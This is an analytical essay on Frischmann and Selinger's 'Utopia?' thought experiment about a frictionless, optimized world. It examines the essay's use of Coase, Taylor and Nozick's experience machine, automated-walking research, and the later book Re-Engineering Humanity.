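# Frischmann and Selinger's "Utopia?": a thought experiment about a frictionless, optimized world

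## The essay and the three ideas it combines

*Utopia?* (2016) is an essay by the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger. It describes a future in which smart technology makes dealings between people effortless, puts all human labor to productive use and keeps everyone happy. They build this world from the ideas of three twentieth-century figures, the economist Ronald Coase, the management theorist Frederick Taylor and the philosopher Robert Nozick, and then ask whether it would be a good one. They reused parts of the essay in their book *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018).

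Frischmann and Selinger wrote "Utopia?" for a conference at UCLA's law school in April 2016. Jennifer Mnookin and Richard Re, who directed the school's Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE), had invited scholars to pick a scientific or technological development that might revolutionize their fields within about fifteen years, and to imagine the law of 2030. Other contributors wrote about robot police, gene editing or violence in virtual reality. In their *Foreword* to the papers, Mnookin and Re (2016) call "Utopia?" "explicitly utopian". That description fits the scenario better than Frischmann and Selinger's opinion of it, since their title ends in a question mark and they remark toward the end that readers will have sensed their doubts.

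The hypothesis is that, over the next few decades, people gradually build smart environments that do what their promoters promise. These environments spread until they connect everywhere people live, and together they serve efficient transactions, productive use of resources, and happiness. *Algorithm and Blues*, a later article by Frischmann for Scientific American, describes the result as a world without congested roads, searches for entertainment, misread social cues, or surprises of any kind, including illnesses.

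Frischmann and Selinger imagine a future that human engineers build and everyone else gradually gets used to. They find this more plausible than the story in which sentient AI enslaves humanity, which they set aside. They think this future is likely enough to take seriously, but add that people could still change direction, even by 180 degrees.

Frischmann and Selinger assume that all the technology works and is designed for human happiness. This assumption is meant to rule out most complaints about smart devices, which concern devices that break, leak data or serve the seller at the buyer's expense. Anything still wrong with the world must then lie in the goals themselves. The assumption also makes the scenario somewhat less realistic. A company that sells smart refrigerators wants revenue, and Frischmann and Selinger say little about what would lead thousands of such companies to work together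 for human happiness.

### Coase's neighbors

Transaction costs are the effort and expense of making an exchange. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) listed them as finding someone to deal with, announcing terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. He first asked what would happen without these costs. His main example was a farmer whose neighbor's cattle stray into the crops.

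In Coase's figures, a third steer destroys three more tons of crop a year, at a dollar a ton, so it costs the farmer $3. Coase doesn't specify the steer's earnings, but suppose they come to $2 a year after other expenses. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer brings in $2 and costs $3, so the cattle-raiser does without it. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the steer and the cattle-raiser will accept anything above $2, so they agree on a price and again there is no third steer. Now suppose the steer earns $5. A cattle-raiser who has to pay for damage keeps it and pays the $3. One who owes nothing also keeps it, because the farmer will offer at most $3. In both examples, the law affects how much money each neighbor ends up with but not the size of the herd.

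Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates the claim that bargaining leads to the most valuable use of resources from the claim that it leads to the same use whoever holds the right at the start. The second claim needs an extra assumption, because a person's wealth, which includes any initial rights, can limit what they can offer. George Stigler, Coase's colleague at the University of Chicago, named the result the Coase Theorem in the 1966 edition of his price theory textbook.

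Frischmann and Selinger retell the Coase theorem with some mockery. In a frictionless world, nobody would need to worry about who owns what or how the law designs ownership, because exchange would lead to efficiency, efficiency to welfare, and welfare to happiness. Coase claimed much less. He argued that there would be nothing to trade without some initial assignment of rights. He counted only the market value of production, and warned that choosing between social arrangements in practice should involve considering their effects "in all spheres of life".

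Frischmann and Selinger then widen the idea of a transaction, whose limits economists already disputed. In *Transaction Costs*, Allen finds two rival definitions in use, one covering the costs of trading across a market and the other the costs of establishing and enforcing property rights. Frischmann and Selinger extend the idea beyond markets because all sorts of human interaction involve delay, effort and misunderstanding. Their boldest example is nudging, which means changing how choices are presented to steer people without forbidding anything. They concede that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made nudging famous, would probably not connect it with Coase. But a nudge toward saving for retirement can count as lowering the cost of a "transaction" between a person and their future self, where the cost is the mistake the person would otherwise make.

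Frischmann and Selinger give three reasons for taking the concept this far: economists already apply market analysis outside markets, many personal interactions involve the same frictions as trades, and smart technology in the essay's imagined world does what markets do in Coase's.

The last of these reasons changes more than they acknowledge. When the farmer pays the cattle-raiser, each decides what the deal is worth, and their agreement is the evidence that both gain. A nudge lacks such evidence, because somebody else has decided that the person's unaided choice would be an error. Coase met a version of this difficulty when he discussed taxing smoke according to its full effect on production. Such a tax would require detailed knowledge of individual preferences, and he could not imagine how anyone would assemble the data. Sensors and algorithms that track what people do all day are an attempt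 to assemble it. The essay's smart environments are therefore connected to Coase's problem through the information he thought unobtainable, but the theorem does not guarantee that a system holding that information would use it as the people concerned would wish.

### Did economists make it a goal?

According to *Utopia?*, Coase meant the frictionless world as a baseline for comparing real institutions. Stigler and many others then presented it as achievable, and therefore as a goal. In their view, transaction costs kept society from utopia, and society ought to eliminate them. Frischmann and Selinger concede that influence is hard to trace and that they may be attributing several influences to one person.

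Frischmann and Selinger are mostly right about Coase. In 1960 he called costless transactions "a very unrealistic assumption", and by Medema's count the bargaining result takes up 14 of the article's 44 pages. He used it against the followers of the economist A. C. Pigou, who wanted governments to tax or restrain harmful activities. If transactions cost nothing, as their own theory assumed, the parties would already have bargained the harm down to its efficient level and the tax would be unnecessary. Coase grew impatient with readers who mistook this assumption for his ideal. In a passage from a 1988 book, which Humphreys (2015) reprinted in *What Ronald Coase Actually Believed*, he denied that a world of zero transaction costs was "Coasian". He wrote that it was the world of the theorists of the day, and that he had hoped "to persuade economists to leave" it. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional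 Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) spoke of "the infamous Coase Theorem" and called it a stepping stone toward the study of economies in which transactions do cost something.

"Baseline" is not quite the right word for this, though. Coase objected to measuring policies against an ideal world because, he argued, nobody has discovered how to get there from here. He wanted analysts to start from something close to the existing situation and ask whether a change would make it better or worse in total.

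The case against Stigler is weaker. He admired Coase's result, and liked to tell of an evening in Chicago when Coase turned a vote of twenty to one for Pigou into twenty-one to none for himself (nobody actually voted, according to Medema). But in his textbook Stigler wrote only that "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal". Medema reads that as a reason not to worry about harmful side effects, since competition would often take care of them. Someone who believes this has little reason to campaign for lower transaction costs. And in a 1972 article that Frischmann and Selinger cite, Stigler wrote that a world of zero transaction costs was as strange as a physical world without friction, which would be an odd comparison to make if he saw that world as a goal. The essay also mentions a smaller group, who thought the frictionless model a fair approximation of many real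 markets, and Stigler seems to belong there.

Coase also wanted lower transaction costs, so wanting them did not distort his work. In 1960 he thought it "obviously desirable" to reduce the need for market transactions. In his Nobel lecture he asked for clear law and light formalities so that rights could change hands cheaply, and he gave money as an example of a device that cuts such costs, since under barter a buyer has to find a seller who wants what the buyer has. Frischmann and Selinger grant in a note that he saw these benefits. But Coase also held that markets, firms and governments all cost something to run, and that a saving in one place can do harm in another, whereas the attitude the essay attacks treats every reduction in friction as a gain. Apart from Stigler, Frischmann and Selinger name no economist who held that view, and their suggestion that the theorem is "emblematic of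 a larger trend" is the more defensible version of the claim.

### Taylor outside the factory

The second end, productivity, comes from Taylor. He thought that factories wasted labor because managers did not know how the work was done, so he and his followers watched workers closely, recorded the details of each task in notebooks, and prescribed a better way to do it. Critics complained, often rightly, that he relied on his own judgment where he lacked data. Frischmann and Selinger reply that those gaps have been shrinking ever since, as cameras and computers have given managers far more data. Hospitals and schools also adopted the method.

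Frischmann and Selinger care most about how Taylorism achieved its results. Besides issuing instructions, managers rebuilt the physical and social surroundings in which people worked, so that a factory produced workers with machine-like habits as well as goods. They call this techno-social engineering, meaning that technologies and social forces together shape how people think, perceive and act. They regard ride-hailing platforms as an extension of Taylorism beyond formal employment, with an algorithm assigning drivers' time on demand, and they expect smart systems eventually to replace the human managers too.

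Frischmann and Selinger then extend Taylor's logic to driving, caring for children, exercise and "virtually any other human activity", since all of these use up time, attention and effort. Applying it to these activities is harder than applying it to a factory, where the owner knows what the factory is for and can count the units it produces. Parents do not agree on what an hour with a child ought to produce, and some would reject the question. Somebody has to choose a measure for child care before anyone can optimize it in Taylor's manner. The essay's point about surroundings applies here, because people who live with a measure long enough may come to accept it as the purpose of what they are doing.

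### Nozick's machine

Happiness, the third end, comes from a thought experiment that Nozick meant as an objection. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A person would float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulated their brain, and would believe they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in, and what could matter to them besides "how our lives feel from inside".

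If only experience matters, there is no reason to refuse. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than experience. They want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, which someone floating in a tank is not, and to have contact with a reality that human beings did not create.

Frischmann and Selinger adapt Nozick's Experience Machine. They note that Nozick kept the engineers who built it in the background and assumed that people could decline to plug in. In their version, the Experience Machine n.0, the machine is the connected environment itself, and people are in it without plugging in.

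After adding Nozick's machine, Frischmann and Selinger state the whole system's objective as "maximum human happiness at minimal social cost". Coase's efficiency and the hedonist's happiness can conflict, so this objective follows less naturally from merging the three visions than they say. For example, someone might be willing to pay a large sum to stay out of the machine but feel happier inside it. Coase's bargaining would keep that person out because it counts willingness to pay, while the combined objective would put the person in because it counts only the feeling. The merger therefore implicitly settles Nozick's question in favor of the hedonist.

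### The value of leaving things open

Frischmann and Selinger contrast this program with how societies usually work. They write that society does not organize its institutions to maximize efficiency, productivity or happiness, whatever some economists may think. In the United States at least, the default is to leave people and shared resources "underdetermined", so that individuals and groups can work out different ends for themselves as conditions change. They call the opposite condition, in which designed systems settle what people do and want, engineered determinism. They justify the default by its option value, arguing that keeping many future uses available is generally worth more than getting the most out of the present one.

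In an invented example, a town can either fit out a plot of land for its best current use, worth 10 a year, or leave it as open ground, worth 6 a year. In the second year, there is a probability *p* that residents will think of a new use worth 30, which is possible only on open ground. Over two years, the fitted-out plot yields 20. The open ground yields 6 in the first year and, in the second, 30 with probability *p* and 6 otherwise, for an expected total of 12 + 24*p*. Leaving the land open is therefore better if *p* is above one third.

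So the claim depends on how often valuable surprises turn up and how hard it is to undo what one has built. Frischmann and Selinger give no figures for either. They instead cite Frischmann's earlier work on infrastructure and the legal scholar Julie Cohen's writing on people's need for room to play, and they concede in a note that openness is not always better. This defense of openness is also somewhat awkward, because the sum above is itself an optimization, only over a longer period. A planner who gave future options their proper weight would leave the plot open as well. Their appeal to self-determination avoids this weakness, because the planner must assign a value to each outcome before calculating, and people in an open environment are still finding out what they value.

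## How the essay argues from automated walking to cheap happiness

*Utopia?* describes the Experience Machine n.0, a network of sensors and computers that people would live inside, as the means of achieving "maximum human happiness at minimal social cost." Frischmann and Selinger think it is an open question whether people will be able to refuse it in practice. They compare the choice with online contracts. A visitor to a website can click "I agree" or leave, but if the designers have arranged the page so that people click automatically, the freedom to choose may be illusory. Leaving the machine would be harder than leaving a website because the machine would also be people's neighborhood.

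### Four ways to get there

Frischmann and Selinger list four ways society could arrive at this world without deciding to: a slippery slope, engineered complacency, the sum of trillions of perfectly rational choices, and the gradual spread of smart systems that manage resources for happiness at low cost. In a note they add a global tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share even though each of them acts sensibly.

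The essay gives each of these only a line, but several can operate at once, as in a story Frischmann (2016) tells in *Thoughts on Techno-Social Engineering of Humans and the Freedom to Be Off*. His son's school district picked the boy, a first-grader, to wear an activity watch for nine days, including in bed and in the shower. The district wanted children to exercise more, and a federal grant paid for the program. The other parents he asked had no objection, which was reasonable, since obesity is a real problem and the watch seemed to have no drawbacks. Frischmann refused. He worried most that wearing the watch teaches children to accept a device that reports on them all day. He then imagines the school board proposing, a few years later, a sensor that monitors brain activity to measure attention. Families used to the watches would find this easier to accept.

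The story explains how people might come to accept a lot of smart technology, but not why that technology would serve their happiness. It also gives some evidence that complacency can end quickly. When Frischmann wrote to the district and called the program "child surveillance", officials who had not considered the issue became eager to discuss it.

### Why the goal favors low expectations

The essay argues that the cheapest way to make large numbers of people perfectly happy is probably to set their expectations very low, because the system then has to supply only slightly more than they expect.

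As an invented example, suppose happiness is what a person gets minus what they expect. Someone who gets 6 and expects 8 has a happiness of −2. The system can supply three more points, which gives 9 − 8 = 1, or lower the person's expectations by three points, which gives 6 − 5 = 1. If supplying a point costs $100 and lowering expectations by a point costs $20, the first method costs $300 and the second $60. After using the second method, the system can also cut what the person gets from 6 to 3, saving $300, and lower their expectations from 5 to 2, for $60. Happiness stays at 1, and the system saves another $240.

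This step fails if happiness does not depend on expectations in this way. Lowering people's expectations does not make them happier if they care only about what they get, and if they also enjoy looking forward to good things, it takes away some of that pleasure.

Psychologists have tested related ideas with gambling tasks. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) models a person's mood as depending partly on a gamble's expected value and partly on surprise, meaning the outcome minus that expected value. Surprise had the greater weight in all of its gambling datasets. If *G* is the outcome, *E* the expected value, and *a* and *b* the weights on expected value and surprise, a single gamble contributes

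*aE* + *b*(*G* − *E*) = *bG* − (*b* − *a*)*E*.

Lowering *E* still improves mood because *b* is larger than *a*. But if *a* is positive, meaning that a good prospect is pleasant in itself, lowering *E* improves mood less than raising *G* by the same amount. With invented weights of 1 for surprise and 0.4 for expected value, lowering expectations by three points adds 1.8 to mood, while raising *G* by three points adds 3. At the prices above, lowering expectations would still improve mood more for the same money.

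The subtraction also oversimplifies what a person "gets". In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. They could see the prize for each car, which varied at random, but had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Every few rounds they rated their happiness. The ratings were much more closely related to how surprising a win or loss was than to how surprising the size of the prize was. This suggests that small prizes might please people as much as large ones, which would be another way to save money.

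However, people who learn from results come to predict them and stop being surprised. Frischmann describes the optimized world as one without surprises. So over many years, the essay's argument works only if "expectations" means people's standards (what they regard as good enough) rather than their predictions.

Frischmann and Selinger's argument about standards relies on the observation that people adapt to their conditions, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* (2024) quotes a review by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, who found that people adapted completely to marriage but not to unemployment or severe disability, even after many years. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* (2026) counts both marriage and unemployment among the events with lasting effects. Making people content without work might therefore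 be expensive. But people who lose a job can remember having one, while the change the essay imagines takes decades, so many people would eventually have nothing better to remember.

Lowered standards would not be new either. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* (2018) cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument that hardship may lead people to adjust their desires to what their situation allows. In Sen's cases the adjustment is a side effect of hardship, whereas in the essay's system there would be a reason to bring it about.

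### From the sidewalk to the leg muscle

Frischmann and Selinger's main example of how people might hand themselves over to such a system is walking. They begin with scenes from *Shephard's Drone*, a novel that Frischmann had written but not yet published. (The author note to Frischmann's *Stretched Too Thin by Social Media* later announced it for February 2019.)

In 2015, one in three people on a crowded sidewalk is absorbed in a phone. Some meander and others stop suddenly. Drivers stuck in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 80 are furious. By 2020, cars drive themselves with the help of sensors in the highway, and traffic flows like a column of contented ants. In 2025, Google brings back Glass, its abandoned headset, with software that controls the wearer's movements. Developers first made this software for accident victims who were paralyzed or had lost control of parts of their bodies.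 Now hundreds of healthy pedestrians move like ants too. Later in the novel, implanted chips connect people to the sensor networks.

Each change in these scenes removes a real annoyance. The argument does not depend on the dates, and a crude version of the walking technology already existed. In *Cruise Control for Pedestrians* (2015), Pfeiffer, Dünte and colleagues attached electrodes to people's thighs and stimulated the sartorius, a long muscle that helps turn the leg outward. The current was only strong enough to turn the leg while the foot was in the air, and the next step then landed pointing slightly to one side.

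They recruited 18 people for a laboratory test. One felt unwell and stopped, and the current had no effect on two others. The remaining 15 walked blindfolded across a room while cameras tracked them, and a technical fault spoiled one person's data. On average, the walkers turned about 16 degrees for every meter they walked, which would take a person around a circle with a radius of about 3.6 meters. But one person turned more than 100 degrees per meter, while three turned too little for the system to steer them. Nine of the 15 said they would use such a system in everyday life.

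Pfeiffer and colleagues then had four men walk two routes in a park, one of 991 meters along paths and another of 552 meters mostly across grass. An experimenter walked behind each man and pressed a button on a phone to turn him left or right. The men had agreed to let the turns happen, and the current did nothing if they stopped. None of them went the wrong way. Two said that they stopped thinking about the signal after a few minutes, and none minded the control, since they could override it at any time.

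Frischmann and Selinger are most interested in what the volunteers did with their freed attention. Pfeiffer told Wired that he hoped to liberate people from staring at maps on their phones, but admitted that most of his volunteers wanted to check email as they walked. Frischmann and Selinger call them "subversive subjects" and conclude that a designer's intentions alone do not determine how people use a technology. That may well be true, but the volunteers are a poor example of it, because they were using the device much as its designers had proposed. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggested that a walker could write a text message, and their opening picture shows a man reading while the system steers him around a lamppost. One of the four men in the park did try reading.

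Frischmann and Selinger next argue, more persuasively, that employers will expect more work once they know people can work while walking. Telling people they don't have to use a technology they dislike then helps little. Many Americans cannot walk or cycle to work, even if they want to, because earlier generations built their towns around cars. Similarly, a device that everyone was free to refuse can become hard to do without.

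### Why a cane is different

Frischmann and Selinger do not object to joining technology to the body. They borrow an example from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in which a blind person skilled with a cane no longer pays attention to it but feels the street through it, almost as if it were a sense organ. An experienced driver feels the same way about a car, while a beginner has to think about where to put her hands. In both cases the tool extends what the person can do, and with it their sense of who they are.

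Frischmann and Selinger object to the reason for handing over the task of walking. Consent doesn't explain their objection, because a walker who picks a destination and lets the system go straight there apparently keeps their autonomy, unlike someone whose legs a hacker has taken over. But someone who hands over walking to free their attention for email is treating the body as an obstacle to mental life, and moving it as a transaction cost to cut. Frischmann and Selinger think that a person who does this habitually may come to feel detached from their own body and see it as a mere commodity.

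Their objection therefore applies to only some users of the device. An elderly person who gets lost and lets it guide them home has gained an ability, much like the person with the cane. A taxi passenger who reads all the way to work hands over far more movement than Pfeiffer's volunteers, who still walked and gave up control only of their turns. Yet few people would say that taking a taxi shows contempt for the body. Frischmann and Selinger could reply that taxi rides are occasional and walking is constant. But then the harm depends on how much people delegate and what the habit does to them, which Frischmann and Selinger would have to establish by observation.

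### From walking to deciding

If the effort of walking is only a burden, so is the effort of chewing, showering or shaving. Frischmann and Selinger then suggest an app that moves a person's cheeks into a smile when it detects that a smile is appropriate, and ask anyone who would stop there to explain why.

Certain transhumanists, who hope that technology will take humanity beyond its biological limits, would not want to stop at automated walking. They look forward to uploading their minds and leaving their bodies behind. In response, Frischmann and Selinger extend the argument to the mind. In the film *The Matrix*, people whose bodies lie in vats still climb stairs and cook food in a simulated world. Frischmann and Selinger suggest the best explanation is that the programmers knew people need this kind of structure for a satisfying mental life. But a system that keeps cutting costs would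 try to remove the simulated chores too, and then the work of thinking, including making decisions, trying things out to discover what one likes, and learning. Only "cheap bliss" would remain. This connects the argument about walking to the one about expectations, because people who no longer work out for themselves what they want could more easily come to want whatever costs least to supply.

The whole series follows only if effort never has value of its own. A person can hand over the walking on one trip without believing this, simply because they think the effort is not worth making that day, just as someone can own a dishwasher and love to cook. There is another reason not to automate smiling, because people take a smile as a sign of what someone feels, and a smile produced by software would no longer show that.

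Even a system with the essay's goal would not necessarily remove all effort and choice, because the goal includes happiness as well as low cost. If climbing stairs or making decisions keeps people satisfied, the system should remove them only when it can provide the same satisfaction more cheaply. In Frischmann and Selinger's own reading of *The Matrix*, the programmers could not do this. Learning may be another source of satisfaction, since mood in Blain and Rutledge's task depended on what people were learning about their chances. An efficient system might therefore keep the learning and shrink the prizes. To reach cheap bliss, it would also have to change what satisfies people.

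One step can lead to another without logically requiring it, if taking the first makes people more likely to take the second. Thaler and Sunstein dismiss such slippery slope arguments against nudging as speculation and want people to judge each proposal on its merits. In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger reply that a good slippery slope argument has to specify plausible mechanisms that lead from one step to the next, and explain why those mechanisms deserve attention. They give the example of satellite navigation, which drivers accepted for directions and which helped make it normal for phones to collect location data continuously. Apps that let people track their friends would have been much harder to sell if they had come first.

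The walking argument only partly meets this standard. Pressure from employers could plausibly lead people from guided walking to working while they walk, but Frischmann and Selinger name nothing comparable that would lead them from guided walking to automatic smiles. Frischmann does suggest a mechanism for decisions. Online contracts train people to click without reading, which is rational each time because reading the terms would be futile, and he thinks the habit carries over to phones and televisions. He admits that this needs testing and that he has only anecdotes and informal surveys to support it so far.

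Frischmann and Selinger also prefer the image of a "slippery-sloped path" to that of a cliff. The pursuit of efficiency, productivity and happiness pulls society down the path, complacency makes it slippery, and cultural resistance slows the descent. This account is more believable than a chain of inevitable steps, but it is also harder to refute, because a society that stopped halfway would still be consistent with it.

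### People who can no longer object

Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge that people who would plug into an experience machine might find the optimized world ideal. Among those who would refuse, they set aside anyone who only doubts that the machine would work, since the thought experiment stipulates that it does. They accept that others may have good reasons to refuse, but find it hard to imagine that such people would still exist in the future, because beliefs, preferences and values would gradually shift as everyone got used to the machine and its purpose.

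Frischmann and Selinger conclude that people must face the question now. For anyone to be able to object later, society might have to preserve underdetermined environments and the freedom to "be off", by which they loosely mean freedom from the kinds of techno-social engineering that lead to this world. They leave open whether people should care if anyone can object in the future.

Frischmann says that people must reasonably be able to exercise this freedom in practice, at least sometimes and for some meaningful portion of their lives. A formal right to disconnect would be of little use to someone whose home, school and job all depended on the system. He thinks people still have this freedom and regularly use it, and he calls his prediction that this will change "admittedly speculative".

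If a system shapes what people want, their later contentment is weak evidence that the system is good. But today's objectors also got their values from surroundings they mostly did not choose, and people two centuries ago would have objected to much that their descendants are right to value. So the disappearance of objectors would not by itself show that anything had gone wrong. The argument is more convincing as a case for keeping the change reversible. A society in which some people still live outside the system can compare the two ways of life, and turn back if it has made a mistake, without having to assume that people today judge correctly.

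The essay's goal of happiness at low cost gives no reason to keep people who object to the system for their own sake. They are expensive to satisfy, and it would be cheaper to have none. Anyone who wants to protect them must value something besides cheap happiness. Here Frischmann and Selinger appeal to humanism. They write that humans are naturally inefficient and costly to sustain, and that the visions they take from Coase and Taylor would reduce the costs of "humans being human". They call the result enslavement to people's own governing principles rather than to machines.

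## What Re-Engineering Humanity made of the essay

In their 2018 book, Frischmann and Selinger list "Utopia?" among the publications they took material from directly. They name the essay in the introduction and repeat its four routes to the optimized world. In chapter 2 they rework the argument about automated walking, and in chapter 13, "To What End?", they rebuild the experience machine.

Frischmann and Selinger also claim less about the future in the book than they did in the essay, where they thought the optimized world likely enough to take seriously. In the book they call the Experience Machine n.0 a metaphor for the combined effects of several real technologies, and say they do not expect anyone to build a version of Nozick's device. Their argument therefore depends less on a forecast, but they need a way to tell whether technology is already harming people as they feared in the essay,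 and much of what they added is meant to provide one.

### What people give up when they outsource

Selinger had made the walking argument before the essay, in a May 2015 Wired UK article on automated walking. In chapter 2, Frischmann and Selinger leave out the scenes from Frischmann's novel and begin with a general account of outsourcing, by which they mean handing physical, mental, emotional or ethical work to someone or something else.

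*Re-Engineering Humanity* lists six effects of outsourcing a task. People put in less effort and become more like spectators (passivity). They control less of what happens (decreased agency), so they deserve less blame or credit for the result (decreased responsibility). They understand less about how the task gets done (increased ignorance) and feel less involved in it (detachment). If outsourcing becomes a habit, they depend on the helper and may lose the skill, or the wish to improve it (decreased independence).

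Frischmann and Selinger accept that outsourcing is often rational and present these effects as drawbacks to weigh. The list strengthens the walking argument. The essay mainly objected to the attitude of treating the body as an obstacle, which is hard to observe, but a researcher could check whether people steered by a device learn the route.

But the list applies equally to hiring a plumber. In chapter 11, Frischmann and Selinger ask whether guided walking differs from riding in a self-driving car, a taxi or a friend's passenger seat. They call the differences subtle and look for them in the abilities each walker or passenger no longer practices. They also say it is difficult to tell when, if ever, someone has become incapable of thinking. This is more cautious than the essay, which describes a slide toward cheap bliss.

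### Humanity's techno-social dilemma

The essay mentioned the tragedy of the commons in a note. In the book, Frischmann and Selinger turn it into one of their main ideas, "humanity's techno-social dilemma". In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's original story, herders share a pasture. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra sheep but bears only a fraction of the damage it does to the grass, so they all add sheep until the pasture is ruined. Frischmann and Selinger think people adopt technology in a similar way, through small decisions that are each reasonable but together harm everyone, including later generations.

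As an invented example, suppose 100 families each decide whether to give a child a tracking watch. A watch is worth 5 points to the family that accepts it. It also makes tracking seem a little more normal, which reduces every family's privacy by 0.1 points, including that of the family that accepted. Accepting brings a family 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 points whatever the others do, so every family accepts. Each family then gains 5 points but loses 100 × 0.1 = 10, which leaves it 5 points worse off than if nobody had taken a watch.

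This model works best where one person's choice changes other people's situation, as when employers start to expect email from everyone who walks to work. It works less well where the person choosing bears the loss. Someone whose sense of direction fades after years of satellite navigation may have chosen badly, but has not used up anything that belongs to other people.

Frischmann and Selinger add that, unlike in the pasture, it is often unclear whether companies are imposing a change, people are choosing it shortsightedly, or both. They refuse to treat users as innocent victims because, they write, we "both herd ourselves and get herded by others".

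In the review *Humanity's Halting Problem*, Riggio (2018) praises the book's account of how technology companies profit from people's data but thinks it is too lenient on the companies. Riggio objects that the image of a slippery slope hides who is acting and who benefits. In Riggio's own account, companies find the least stressful way for people to reach their goals, build it, and make money from everyone who takes it. This is compatible with the dilemma, which explains why people accept each offer, while Riggio explains why companies keep making them. Riggio's account also gives more reason to doubt that companies seeking revenue would ever build the essay's benevolent utopia.

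### A Turing test for people

Frischmann and Selinger propose a two-step test for judging whether an environment is harming people. They adapt it from the mathematician Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine might count as intelligent if a judge exchanging typed messages with it could not tell it from a person. They are interested in the opposite case, in which people become hard to tell from machines.

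The first step is an experiment, real or imagined, that compares people in some setting with a programmed, fully predictable "simple machine". If an observer cannot tell them apart, a metaphorical yellow light comes on. The second step is to ask whether the people have lost anything that matters. The light turns red if they have and green if they have not.

Someone who multiplies large numbers as quickly and accurately as a calculator sets off the yellow light, but it turns green because this person has gained a skill. Frischmann and Selinger worry more about rationality. People's choices show biases that a machine following the rules of rational choice would not have. If nudges removed every bias, that difference would disappear, and Frischmann and Selinger ask whether this would dehumanize people. In his Scientific American article, Frischmann answers that a world of perfect rationality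 would be a nightmare, partly because apparent irrationality can come from a conflict among a person's values.

In a real case from 2014, a New York Times writer became convinced that an American Express representative on the phone was a computer, but the representative was a person in India. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that the call center's scripts and rules left the employee little room to sound human.

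An observer can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the surroundings. At one of the annual Turing test competitions, judges mistook a woman named Cynthia Clay for a computer three times, at least once because she knew so much about Shakespeare. The first step can therefore give a false positive, so the conclusion has to rest mostly on the second.

The test could also miss the kind of harm the essay describes. A person whose tastes a system had carefully shaped might still talk and joke like anyone else. Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge part of this problem when they say a test for not thinking is probably impossible without some knowledge of what is going on in the person's mind. The second step also requires a view of what matters about being human, which is the subject of chapter 13.

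### Flipping a coin for your life

*Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, an open-access chapter adapted from "To What End?", begins with Nozick's machine. The machine's main attraction was bliss, which might make readers suspicious or guilty. Frischmann and Selinger remove the bliss. In their version, a woman called Jane would have exactly the same experiences on the machine as off it.

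A hedonist thinks that how well a life goes depends only on how it feels, so she has to say that Jane's two lives are equally good and should be willing to choose between them by flipping a coin. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that most people would refuse to flip the coin and would stay off the machine, because they value free will and would know, when choosing, that any later feeling of freedom would be an illusion.

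Frischmann and Selinger then reverse the case. You learn that you are already on a machine and have one chance to unplug into a real life identical to your current one. They predict that few people would flip a coin here either, but that most would stay plugged in. They reason that people would not really believe what they had been told, and so would keep betting that their present life is free. They admit that this reaction partly "fights the hypothetical".

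The guarantee of identical lives is a problem for this explanation. If someone can promise in advance that Jane's free life will match a programmed one in every detail, her free life is as predictable as the programmed one. Many philosophers think a predictable choice can still be free. But Frischmann and Selinger fear a world of "fully predictable and programmable people", and in this example Jane's two lives differ only in the programming.

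### What people say they would choose

Psychologists offer status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are, as a rival explanation for both predictions. The bias could make people refuse to plug in and refuse to unplug.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a test of this idea. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling of the scenario, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 21 of 24 preferred to stay on the machine. When it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, half still preferred to stay. If people cared a great deal about contact with reality, more of them would probably have chosen the life in Monaco. But with only 24 students, the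 true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) reports further criticism by Basil Smith, who pointed out that De Brigard's cases treated relationships differently from Nozick's. Smith also tested a similar scenario on a more varied group in two countries. When the story emphasized how different life outside would be, 71 percent of Smith's group and 59 percent of De Brigard's students preferred to stay.

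Frischmann and Selinger cite De Brigard for their claim that most people would not unplug. His results support the claim only loosely, because in each version he tested, life after unplugging differed from life before, whereas Frischmann and Selinger promise that it would be the same. De Brigard still defends the psychological explanation. In his 2025 book chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

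Weijers first tried Nozick's own scenario on 79 first-year students, and 66 of them chose reality. Some refused the machine for reasons Nozick did not intend. According to *The Experience Machine* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 9 percent of those who refused said roughly that it would be depressing to come out every two years, as Nozick's 1974 version requires.

Weijers then wrote a story meant to remove such distractions. A stranger named Boris has spent half his life on a machine and half in reality without knowing it, and now has to settle in one or the other. Since he has lived both ways, neither is the status quo. His machine life would be much more enjoyable. This time 54.5 percent of 77 students said Boris should choose the machine.

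The status quo seems to explain only part of the change. In an earlier run, Weijers compared this story with one in which Boris had only been offered a place on a machine. In the original story, 60 percent chose the machine, compared with 48 percent in the offer version, a difference of 12 points. The gap between the Boris story and Nozick's scenario was about 38 points, so most of it must come from other changes, such as choosing for a stranger and ruling out malfunctions.

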